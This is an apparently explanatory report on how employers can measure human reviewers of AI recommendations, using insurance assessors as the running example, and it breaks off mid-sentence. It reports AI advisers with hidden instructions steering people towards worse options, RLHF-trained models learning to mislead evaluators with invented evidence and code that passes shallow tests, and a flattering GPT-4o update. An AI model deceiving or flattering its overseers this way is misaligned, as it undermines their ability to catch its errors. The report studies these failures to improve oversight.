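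Some details of the trial fit going along better than persuasion. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so they probably didn't weigh the options. Going along also saved them work, because the agent was writing the code. Other details fit persuasion better. The agent made a good case for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. On 77% of decisions, it gave its view before the analyst had taken a side, when many analysts probably had no opinion yet. It is reasonable for an analyst without an opinion to accept the only argument they have been given.

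Further experiments could separate the two by changing one part of the advice at a time. Suppose the AI's verdict and its supporting arguments together give a flip rate of 70 points among an insurer's assessors. These invented figures show what would happen with assessors who respond only to arguments and with assessors who respond only to the AI's authority:

| What the assessor sees | Flip rate if arguments persuade her | Flip rate if she defers to the AI |
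|---|---|---|
| The AI's verdict and its arguments | 70 | 70 |
| The AI's verdict alone | 0 | 70 |
| The AI's verdict, with the best arguments for both options | 0 | 70 |
| The same one-sided arguments in a colleague's name, without the AI's verdict | 70 | 0 |

Real assessors would fall somewhere in between. In the last design, the assessor may defer to colleagues too, so the insurer should also try presenting the arguments in an unsigned note. Leaving out the verdict does not completely hide it, because a list of reasons for repair makes the writer's view fairly obvious. The insurer could also vary the quality of the arguments. If she is judging them on their merits, weak arguments should move her less than strong ones. To rule out convenience as an explanation, the insurer could have the paperwork for both options ready to send.

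Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, in which raters saw the AI's evidence but not its verdict, resembles one of these designs. It did not randomise which side the evidence supported, so it cannot provide a flip rate.

What the employer should do depends on why assessors follow the AI. If they are responding to one-sided arguments, the AI should present the best case for each option, which is one of the researchers' suggestions. If they are deferring, that won't be enough, and the AI should ask for the assessor's view before giving its own. Persuasion is still a concern for a company paying for a second opinion, because an assessor who has heard only the AI's side of every question will tend to make the AI's mistakes, however carefully she listens.

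### Changing only the label

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested the effect of the stated source of a recommendation in an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts graded student work with the help of recommended grades. The researchers told one group that the recommendations came from an AI and another that they came from a human grader. The recommendations were identical, so any difference between the groups must come from the label.

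Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reports that when a recommended grade was harsher than the expert's own view, experts raised it by more if they thought an AI had produced it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they had a special respect for AI. What Parker calls the "equity gap" was 22% larger under the AI label, but the article does not give the size of the gap itself, so the difference could be many marks or very few. The article also suggests elsewhere that the label can relax experts' judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the main finding.

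The result does not rule out deference to AI, because the experts could have deferred to both the AI and the human adviser, but less to the AI. It does suggest that labelling advice as AI need not make people more likely to follow it, at least when the advice is severe and they feel sorry for the person it affects. An insurance assessor may similarly be more willing to overturn the AI's refusals than its approvals. The insurer could check this by calculating the flip rate separately for claims where the choice is between a smaller and a larger payment.

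### Changing how good the AI is

Randomisation can also show how reviewers respond to an AI's accuracy. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

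Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right on 75%, about 85% or all of the applications, and told them which they had. They judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with the AI and feedback. The main results come from the last 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

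Recruiters with a more accurate AI followed it more often. Those with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than any other group, including the group with no AI. On average they also made better judgements than recruiters with the 85% AI, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, not on the yes-or-no decisions alone. The perfect AI helped most, even though recruiters did not always follow it.

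Dell'Acqua attributes this to the effort of checking. In the accompanying model, a recruiter who checks an application properly is always right, but the effort cancels out a fraction C of the value of a right answer. She should therefore check only if the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C. Suppose C is 10%. If each of the AI's answers has an 80% chance of being right, she checks them all and is always right. If the chance is 95%, she accepts the answers unchecked and is right 95% of the time. The better AI leads to worse final decisions, even though her choice not to check is sensible given the effort involved.

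The model assumes that checking always works, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification. A more serious problem with the experiment is that the AI's real and stated accuracy changed together. Recruiters might have relaxed because of the number in their instructions or because of the recommendations they saw. An employer could separate these two causes by giving everyone the same recommendations and varying only the stated accuracy, as Lijo did with AI reviewers.

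Experienced recruiters accounted for much of the benefit of the weaker AI. They did better than inexperienced recruiters with the 75% AI and worse with the 85% and perfect ones, apparently because they were more willing to depart from the AI's advice. Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may sometimes get better decisions from a less accurate AI. The yes-or-no decisions did not clearly improve, so the evidence seems too thin to justify buying a less accurate system. The study is better evidence that telling assessors how accurate their AI is will change how much effort they make.

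### Changing what the reviewer sees

The fact-checkers in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) had the opposite problem to the analysts. In the first of two online experiments, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material were true. They could search the web, and they saw a probability from GPT-4o that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for instance, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

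If the AI gives a probability x, someone who simply follows it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers estimated how often people were actually right at each value of x:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of people who saw it | Accuracy of following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People improved on the AI when it was unsure, but they would have done better to follow it when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. They also made less effort when it was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated at 100% than on one it rated at 50%.

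Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of this to overconfidence. People gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight but trusted their own evidence too much. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

From these estimates, the researchers predicted the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, and then tested all five on new participants in a second experiment:

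| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 75.1% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No AI probability for the individual statement | 74.8% |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% |
| People | One of three broad levels of probability | 73.2% |
| People | No AI probability for the individual statement | 67.3% |

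All five results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The AI alone would have been right on 73.3%.

The 0.3-point difference between the top two rows is the most useful result for an insurer. Once the AI had dealt with the cases where it was confident, showing people its recommendations on the others added almost nothing. An insurer in the same position would lose little by withholding the AI's recommendations from its assessors, and it would get judgements that the AI had not influenced. But nobody would review the claims on which the AI was confident and wrong.

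The best division of work between people and AI also changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated it for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The new division still sent some statements to people, but was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. On a task like this, an employer could no longer justify human review by average accuracy alone.

It is unclear why the fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight while the analysts followed it so readily. The fact-checkers saw only a percentage, could look up the answer and learned after each statement whether they had been right. The analysts heard a fluent argument on a question with no right answer, from an agent that was doing most of the work. Nobody has varied these features within one experiment, so an insurer should not assume that its assessors will behave like either group.

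### Advisers with a hidden aim

In a study published in *PNAS* in September 2026, Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomised whether an AI adviser had secret instructions to promote an option they had designed to be worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated options in financial or emotional dilemmas before and after talking to an adviser. The advisers with secret instructions shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial dilemmas and 20 in the emotional ones.

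Between 76% and 87% of participants still called the AI advisers helpful, so assessors' satisfaction with an AI is poor evidence that it advises them well. Giving the adviser a set of known manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and a few participants suspected an ulterior motive.

### Running the test on insurance claims

An insurer that wants to measure flip rates should first have two senior assessors confirm that both options are acceptable on each test claim. The AI must also be able to argue honestly for either option. Customers should not receive less money because the AI's recommendation was randomised, so the insurer could use claims it has already settled, or pay the larger amount whatever the assessor decides.

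With 100 test claims, the insurer can measure one assessor's flip rate to within about 14 points if the rate is near 70, and about 20 points if it is near zero. That is enough to tell an assessor who nearly always follows the AI's advice from one who rarely does. Comparing different forms of advice, such as verdicts without arguments, would take many more claims, so it is more realistic for a whole department.

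An assessor with a high flip rate may still be competent. She may follow the AI when either option is acceptable and save her attention for claims where the AI could be wrong. The insurer can check this by comparing her flip rate with her catch rate on planted errors. An assessor with a flip rate of 72 points who catches 90% of the planted errors may be using her time well.

Her flip rate would still matter to customers if the AI always made the same recommendation. Suppose assessors working alone would choose repair for 500 of 1,000 kitchen claims and replacement for the rest. With a flip rate of 72 points, equally strong in both directions, an AI that always recommended repair would raise the number of repairs to about 860. About 360 customers would get a repaired kitchen instead of a new one, and an auditor who checked their files one at a time would find no mistakes.

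## When the AI shapes the cases and the answer key

An insurer can measure the AI's influence without knowing the right answers, but it needs an answer key to measure accuracy or catch rates. It usually builds the key from its own records, such as the final decision on a settled claim, a senior assessor's second look or the result of a complaint. If the AI influenced those records, some of its mistakes are now in the key, and an assessor who corrects those mistakes is marked wrong.

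### How a contaminated key reverses a ranking

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no claims, and an assessor who works from the file alone is right on 92%. Her errors are independent of the AI's, so she is right on 92% of claims whether or not the AI is. The key is correct except that it copies half of the AI's errors, and which half has nothing to do with her answers. Over 1,000 claims, the marks look like this:

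| Claims | Number | Marks for copying the AI | Claims the assessor gets right | Marks for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, key right | 900 | 900 | 828 | 828 |
| AI wrong, key right | 50 | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| AI wrong, key copies the error | 50 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 920 | 878 |

The assessor is more accurate than the AI but scores only 87.8%, while anyone who copies the AI scores 95%. On the 50 claims where the key is wrong, she loses a mark for each of her 46 right answers and gains one for each of her four mistakes.

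Let p be the AI's accuracy, r the assessor's, and k the share of the AI's errors that the key copies. Then

score for copying the AI = p + k(1 − p)

score for the independent assessor = r − k(1 − p)(2r − 1)

With these accuracies, the scores are equal when k is about 11%, so eleven wrong answers in a key of 1,000 are enough to hide her advantage.

This result assumes that her errors are independent of the AI's. A colleague who is also right on 92% of claims, but errs only where the AI does, would score 95%. The insurer would score the colleague 7 points higher than an equally accurate assessor because the colleague makes the same mistakes as the AI. Most assessors would fall between the two, since claims that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too.

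Random mistakes in the key do less harm. If the 50 wrong answers had nothing to do with the AI, a reviewer who copied the AI would score 86.0% and the independent assessor would still score 87.8%, so the two would be ranked correctly. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* gave a similar result for medical tests. Comparisons of two tests' sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors closely followed the key's and the other's did not.

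*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study in which a test may have scored too low because it was judged against a less accurate one. The study compared chest scans for COVID-19 with a laboratory test that can miss early infections. The scans cleared only 25% of the patients who tested negative in the laboratory. The true figure for uninfected patients may be higher, because some of the scans' apparent false alarms may have been infections that the laboratory test missed.

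### Adjudicators who have seen the AI's answer

An AI can influence the answer key most directly through the person who sets it. Medical researchers use the term *incorporation bias* for cases where the test being evaluated is part of the standard used to judge it. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of scans for blocked shunts, which are tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The key was the surgeons' decision to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. A closely related problem, *diagnostic review bias*, occurs when someone interprets a separate reference test after learning the first test's result, and so may look harder for what the first test found.

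An insurer that uses its assessors' final decisions as the answer key risks incorporation bias, because the assessors saw the AI's recommendation when they made those decisions. If the insurer asks a senior assessor to recheck a claim with the recommendation still on the screen, it risks diagnostic review bias.

Sometimes the AI's own answers help set the answer key. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study that compared commercial AI software with radiologists on X-rays of cats and dogs. The study treated the majority opinion as correct and included the AI's opinion in the count. When the radiologists were evenly split, the AI's opinion therefore helped determine the answer it was scored against.

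Hiding the AI's answer from an adjudicator is not enough if the adjudicator has only the same limited evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review, covers 44 studies of AI that detects inflammation around the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the answer key was a person's reading of the same image the AI had read. When researchers examined tissue from human jaws, they found that readers of a single digital X-ray had detected only 27% of the disease, compared with 89% for readers of three-dimensional scans. If the AI and the person both miss disease that the X-ray cannot show, the AI's answer is marked correct. The same can happen when an adjudicator and an AI look at the same photographs of a wet wall, since neither can see the damp behind it.

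Using a second AI as adjudicator doesn't avoid the problem. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave language models items to judge with an earlier verdict attached as background. On human-labelled industry data, a wrong earlier verdict prevented 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgements into the wrong answer.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

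Checking every claim is expensive, so an insurer may recheck only those on which the assessor and the AI disagree. It then misses the claims that both get wrong. The independent assessor and the AI in the table are both wrong on only eight claims in 1,000, so both scores rise by 0.8 points and the ranking doesn't change. But an assessor who accepts every recommendation never disagrees with the AI, so the insurer rechecks nothing, and she and the AI both score 100%. Her excess joint error would also be zero, because the answer key contains no joint errors.

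Laboratories call this practice *discrepant resolution*. Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues (2026) used it in *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, a study of a brain infection test that involves no AI. The test found 222 (85.4%) of the 260 infections that the comparison methods had found. After the researchers looked further into the 62 results on which the test and the comparison methods disagreed, the figure rose to 95.3%.

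The researchers didn't retest any results on which the methods agreed, so retesting could only increase agreement. On the published counts, tossing a coin for each of the 62 results would have raised the figure to about 92%. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the researchers retested with other laboratory methods, and they publish both figures. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, devotes an appendix of its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* to the problems with retesting only disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, notes that experts generally advise against it.

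Even a careful design can have this problem. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a collection of texts labelled for what they reveal about the speaker, showed annotators the language model's labels only after they had made their own. An expert then settled a set of cases chosen mainly for disagreement. This review caught omissions by the annotators, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which the model had labelled correctly. To catch what the annotators and the model had both overlooked, the expert would also have needed a random sample of the agreements.

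### Outcomes that appear only for some decisions

An insurer might prefer to wait and see how claims turn out, but it learns the outcomes of only some decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017. In their main example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and nobody finds out whether the defendants who were kept in jail would have turned up in court.

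Insurance customers complain about refusals but rarely about overpayments. If the insurer counts upheld complaints as errors, an assessor who pays every claim in full will have almost no recorded errors.

When the AI chooses which claims to investigate, it can look more accurate than it is, and human assessors can look less accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, the AI flags 60 of them, and the insurer investigates only flagged claims. The insurer will know of only those 60 frauds, so the AI will seem to catch 100% of fraud when it catches 60%. An assessor who suspected another 20 fraudulent claims will appear to have raised 20 false alarms.

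Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, and it is common in studies of AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, names it as the main limitation of the 13 studies it covers. Only seven of the studies used a cancer registry to check whether women with a negative screening result were later diagnosed with cancer. The other six reported only the cancers that screening had found.

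### Claims that no person sees

Automatic processing removes cases from the record. Suppose the AI settles 8,000 of 10,000 claims and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 80 errors. It passes the other 2,000, which it is unsure about, to assessors with recommendations that are wrong 15% of the time, which adds 300 errors. If the assessors catch 60% of those 300, they catch 180, or 47% of all 380 errors.

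An answer key built from the 2,000 reviewed claims would therefore overstate how many of the AI's errors people catch. It would also put the AI's accuracy at 85%, when it is actually 96.2%, and it would include none of the mistakes the AI makes with confidence.

Selecting cases by the AI's failures causes a different problem, because it also picks up errors in the answer key. An insurer might build a hard test for its assessors from every claim on which the AI's answer differs from the key. If the AI is wrong on 5% of claims and the key is wrong on an unrelated 2%, they will differ on 6.8%, and the AI will be right on more than a quarter of those. Assessors would then lose marks for accepting correct recommendations. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found the same problem in image recognition, where some benchmarks keep only pictures that models get wrong. The paper estimated that about 39% of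 the labels were wrong in part of one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, although this estimate rests on a single annotator's blind judgements.

### Labels move towards the model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how far an AI's suggestions can change an answer key. The researchers hired 410 people through Prolific to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about vaccines and local support, and 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label entered the key if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without AI suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, an open model.

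Groups working alone chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. Groups that saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The researchers then used the groups' labels to score the models, as a developer might. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the right labels a model finds with how many of its labels are right:

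| Model | F1 against people working alone | F1 against people who saw that model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both columns. Only the key had changed.

The suggestions would also have changed what researchers concluded from the conversations. Annotators working alone found "basing decisions on data" four times as a reason for vaccine decisions, which made it one of the rarest. It became one of the most common, with 19 instances, when annotators had GPT-4's suggestions. Assisted annotators didn't work faster, although they had an extra question to answer. They were more confident that they had understood the task.

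The labels are subjective, so the new answer key could be better than the old one. GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that tired annotators had missed. But the F1 score would have risen whether the suggestions were good or bad, as long as people accepted them. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating a model on labels it influenced is not accepted practice, but they expect it to become more common as people are asked only to approve a model's labels.

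Expertise may not prevent this. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), expert annotators' labels matched a language model's 43.9% of the time when the experts worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. The same circularity can arise without people. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a search system that consistently scored higher when a language model judged the relevance of its results than when people did.

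A more recent experiment tested whether the choice of answer key changes what researchers conclude about AI assistance. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without. The AI had been trained on the labels of a public collection of X-rays. Scored against those labels, the students' accuracy was 60.4% without the AI and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain.

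A radiologist and two trainees then graded the 50 X-rays without seeing the labels or the AI's answers. They placed 23 in a doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic. When the other 27 were scored against their grades, the AI raised students' accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the doubtful X-rays, where the AI steered students towards the collection's label although the graders thought there was no definite answer.

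The new key also changed which students seemed to rely on the AI too much. On two X-rays, the AI and the old labels both indicated a healthy knee, but the experts found arthritis. Students had accepted the AI's answer on these X-rays 51 times in total. Under the new key, those 51 acceptances changed from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

Baltay and colleagues looked for errors that the AI and the old labels shared and found no sign of a common bias, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI had contaminated the old key. On the 27 clear X-rays, the AI's benefit was also small and non-significant when measured with the old labels, so the difference between the two keys' results came mostly from leaving out the doubtful cases. The new key may not be better, because the three experts' grades matched only a little more often than chance before they discussed them. The safer conclusion is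 that 50 X-rays and two defensible keys were enough to produce different answers about whether the AI helped.

### Agreement among reviewers who share a tool

When there is no answer key, employers often check whether reviewers agree with each other. This is reasonable if the reviewers work separately, because two people who give the same answer have usually both found the right one. But agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right if both have seen the same AI's answer.

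Suppose two assessors are each right on 85% of yes-or-no claims and their errors are independent. They agree on 74.5% (0.85² + 0.15²). The insurer then introduces an AI that is also right on 85% of claims, with errors unrelated to theirs, and both assessors start accepting its answer unread on the same 60% of claims. They now agree on

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.745 = 89.8%

of claims, and each is still right on only 85%. The insurer would see a 15-point rise in consistency, and might well credit its training course.

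Schroeder and colleagues found such a rise. The share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five people in a group chose was 8% when they worked alone and 38% when the screen had already highlighted the suggestions. High agreement in published research can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), pairs of people checked a language model's labels for online posts and agreed with each other between 82.0% and 98.8% of the time. The paper reports that the reviewers had seen the model's labels before deciding. They may have agreed because the categories were clear, but the agreement figures cannot separate that from the model's influence.

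### Models trained on reviewers' approval

Developers can also train the AI with approval as the answer key. Mitchell and colleagues warned that careless approvals could then make later outputs harder to check. Wen and colleagues had already tested this kind of training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve.

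"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" used two tasks with known right answers, questions about long passages and programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether each of a model's answers was correct. After training, the models' answers convinced people more often but were no more likely to be right. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs. The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried but failed more thorough ones.

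A developer who looked only at approval would have recorded an improvement. The effect could be smaller where reviewers have time and expertise, because the researchers deliberately gave people little time and used automatic stand-ins for human approval as the training reward.

A less controlled example followed in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have contributed. Users who tried the update before its full release had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had thought its behaviour slightly off. If an insurer's supplier retrains the AI on assessors' approvals, a rising approval rate is equally weak evidence that the AI has improved.

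### When the categories change

An answer key can also become outdated when the categories it uses change. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, argues that this is happening in precision medicine, which groups patients by molecular markers, predicted risk or likely response to a drug. Doctors become experts by repeatedly seeing the same kinds of disease. Precision medicine splits some of those diseases into several, connects others that used to be separate, and adds conditions that doctors did not recognise before.

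One example is *minimal residual disease*. After treatment for a blood cancer, a patient can be in remission by the usual criteria while a very sensitive test still detects traces of the cancer. The patient has not relapsed but may not be cured. A doctor who recognises remission as well as ever may still struggle to explain what this result means.

Germenis calls this mismatch between a doctor's skill and a changed disease category "ontological deskilling". The doctor's old skills are intact, rather than lost through lack of practice. Germenis would suspect ontological deskilling only if the category has changed, the doctor's difficulty comes mainly from that change, and lack of practice, missing information or bad AI advice doesn't explain the difficulty. AI is not the only cause, but it contributes when doctors have to act on risk scores and patient groups that an algorithm has produced.

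Germenis argues that this differs from the ordinary need to keep up with medicine. Doctors develop expert recognition through stable patterns, so a course on the latest categories won't restore it if the categories keep changing. Germenis rejects the word "obsolescence" because doctors still need the old skills. The argument is plausible for fields such as cancer genetics, but it is conceptual, and the article includes no measurements of doctors' performance.

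Germenis also argues that there is no fixed benchmark for detecting this kind of deskilling, because the disease category has changed. That is right if the benchmark is a set of old diagnoses, because a doctor could pass such a test while being poorly prepared for current patients. But it seems too pessimistic about categories that exist to predict something. An examiner could ask doctors to estimate the risk of relapse for patients with residual disease and later see who relapsed, although treatment would affect the outcome. It is harder to say which grouping is right when one predicts relapse best and another best explains the symptoms.

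Similarly, if an insurer's AI began to sort claims by how likely they were to end in court, an assessor who was excellent at telling storm damage from wear would have no particular skill at judging the AI's estimates.

### Building a key the AI has not influenced

The most general remedy is *blind adjudication*, in which experts decide the right answer from the original evidence without seeing the AI's output or the reviewer's decision. They can still learn from the AI after recording their answers, as they did in *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents. Three people judged each of 100 attempts and locked their answers before seeing the automatic judge's verdicts. By majority vote, they rated 89 attempts successful, while the automatic judge rated 69 successful. Once they saw its reasons, they found most of its verdicts acceptable. The researchers did not count this later agreement as independent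 evidence of accuracy, because the explanations might have swayed people.

Reviewers of medical AI now look for blinding. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a 2026 guideline, asks researchers to state whether the people who set the reference standard had seen the AI's output. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of dental AI, treated a lack of blinding alone as enough to rate a study's reference standard at high risk of bias.

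Blind adjudication is expensive. If two experts each spend 20 minutes per claim on 600 claims, the insurer pays for 400 hours of work. If the AI's summary has replaced the original documents in the file, someone also has to retrieve the originals. Experts can also share a gap in their knowledge, as when 12 experienced teachers all accepted the same error in a video about cell division.

An insurer that can't afford to adjudicate its whole key can use those 600 claims to check whether the AI has influenced the key. If the key is wrong on 5% of claims, the experts will find about 30 wrong answers. On a yes-or-no claim, a wrong answer in the key matches the AI's only if the AI is also wrong. If the AI is wrong on 10% of claims, about three of the 30 should match its answers by chance, or more if the same claims are hard for everybody. If nearly all 30 match, the AI's errors have probably entered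 the key.

A cheaper option is to use claims that the insurer settled before it introduced the AI. The assessors could not have copied the AI's answers, but they made mistakes, and policy wording and types of fraud have changed since. The AI may also have been trained on these claims. It could then repeat the assessors' mistakes and be marked correct, so the insurer should use old claims that were not in the training data.

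Physical evidence and later events often make a better answer key than any expert's opinion. A builder who opens the wall can see whether there is damp behind it. But builders don't open every wall, so the insurer has to choose some at random or it will recreate the problem of selective labels. Pavlou and colleagues point out that giving every patient the definitive test may not be ethical, and homeowners may likewise object to having a wall opened. Later events take time to appear, and the result can depend on how long researchers wait. Among studies that used later symptoms to check early scans for multiple sclerosis, those with shorter follow-up tended to overstate how many cases the scans had detected.

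For claims that the AI settles alone, the insurer needs people to judge a random sample without seeing the AI's decisions. If it samples 500 of the 8,000 automatic claims and finds five errors, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%, or roughly 25 to 185 wrong decisions. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that a few such cases can greatly change the result. In one simulated data set, the corrected accuracy score, on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.550 to 0.852 when they varied the number of missed cases found from zero to four. A small sample can reveal a serious failure in automatic processing, but it can't measure a low error rate precisely. It may also reveal that the insurer owes some customers money.

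### Where no outside standard exists

For some decisions, such as whether to replace a ten-year-old kitchen, no inspection can establish the right answer. Scoring an assessor against a chosen panel of experts then measures only how often the assessor agrees with that panel. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends describing such results as agreement rather than accuracy when there is no true standard.

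If the insurer can at least estimate how often its key is wrong, it can correct some scores. In the example at the start of this section, the key is wrong on 5% of claims and the independent assessor scores 87.8%. Her true accuracy is

(0.878 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 92%

The same formula would put the AI's accuracy at 100%, when it is 90%. The correction works only for someone whose errors are unrelated to the errors in the key, so it fails for the AI and for any assessor who follows the AI's answers.

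The insurer can also score the same decisions against more than one defensible key and publish all the results. Baltay and colleagues did this with the 23 doubtful X-rays, treating them first as healthy and then as arthritic. The AI had no clear benefit either way. But when the doubtful knees counted as healthy, most of the students' over-reliance came from accepting the AI's false alarms, and when they counted as arthritic, all of it came from accepting the AI's failures to detect disease. An employer who used only one of those keys could have trained its reviewers to look for the wrong kind of mistake without knowing it.

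## Testing reviewers without the AI to detect loss of skill

An insurer can't measure how well an assessor would decide claims alone if she always sees the AI's recommendation, even with a perfect answer key. If she accepts every recommendation, she is as accurate as the AI, whether she would be right on 90% of claims by herself or on 60%. The insurer therefore has to give her an unaided test, in which she decides a sample of claims from the original files, without the AI's recommendation or summary. The sample should include routine claims that the AI normally settles by itself, because she gets the least practice on those.

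Even a short experiment can show a gap between aided and unaided performance. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask an AI for help. They performed better with the AI than they did afterwards without it. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But people chose whether to ask, so some of that difference may have existed from the start.

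One low score doesn't show that an assessor has lost skill. The insurer also needs her score from before it introduced the AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in her unaided accuracy from 90% to 84%, it would have to test her on about 490 claims in each of the two tests. As with planted errors, a gradual decline is easier to detect across a department than in one assessor.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

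*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after working with AI. The study followed doctors who use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

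In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The date of each examination then determined whether the AI was switched on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months or so before the AI's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

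The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before they had the AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

### Other reasons the rate could have fallen

Nobody knows how many patients in these examinations had adenomas that the doctors missed. The detection rate is roughly the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the doctor's chance of finding one. If the share of patients with adenomas fell from 35.5% to 28%, the detection rate of a doctor who consistently finds adenomas in 80% of the patients who have them would fall from 28.4% to 22.4%.

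The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the result. But Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record, and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of examinations. If the later patients had been healthier, the doctors should also have found fewer advanced adenomas, but the number per examination stayed the same. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because there were only about 90 advanced adenomas in total.

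The suspension also affected workload. The centres performed 1,382 eligible examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Because they had data from only one period before the AI was introduced, they also couldn't check whether detection was already falling or usually falls in winter.

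The rate with the AI switched on was 25.3% (186 of 734), lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If they had lost only the ability to work alone, the AI should have made up for it. Both rates would be low if something had affected all the examinations, such as different patients or more work, or if the doctors had become less careful whether or not the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that earlier trials may have overstated the AI's benefit because using it had already weakened the skills of the doctors in the control groups.

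The results also depend heavily on where and by whom the examinations were done. The rates at each centre, some of them calculated from the published totals, were:

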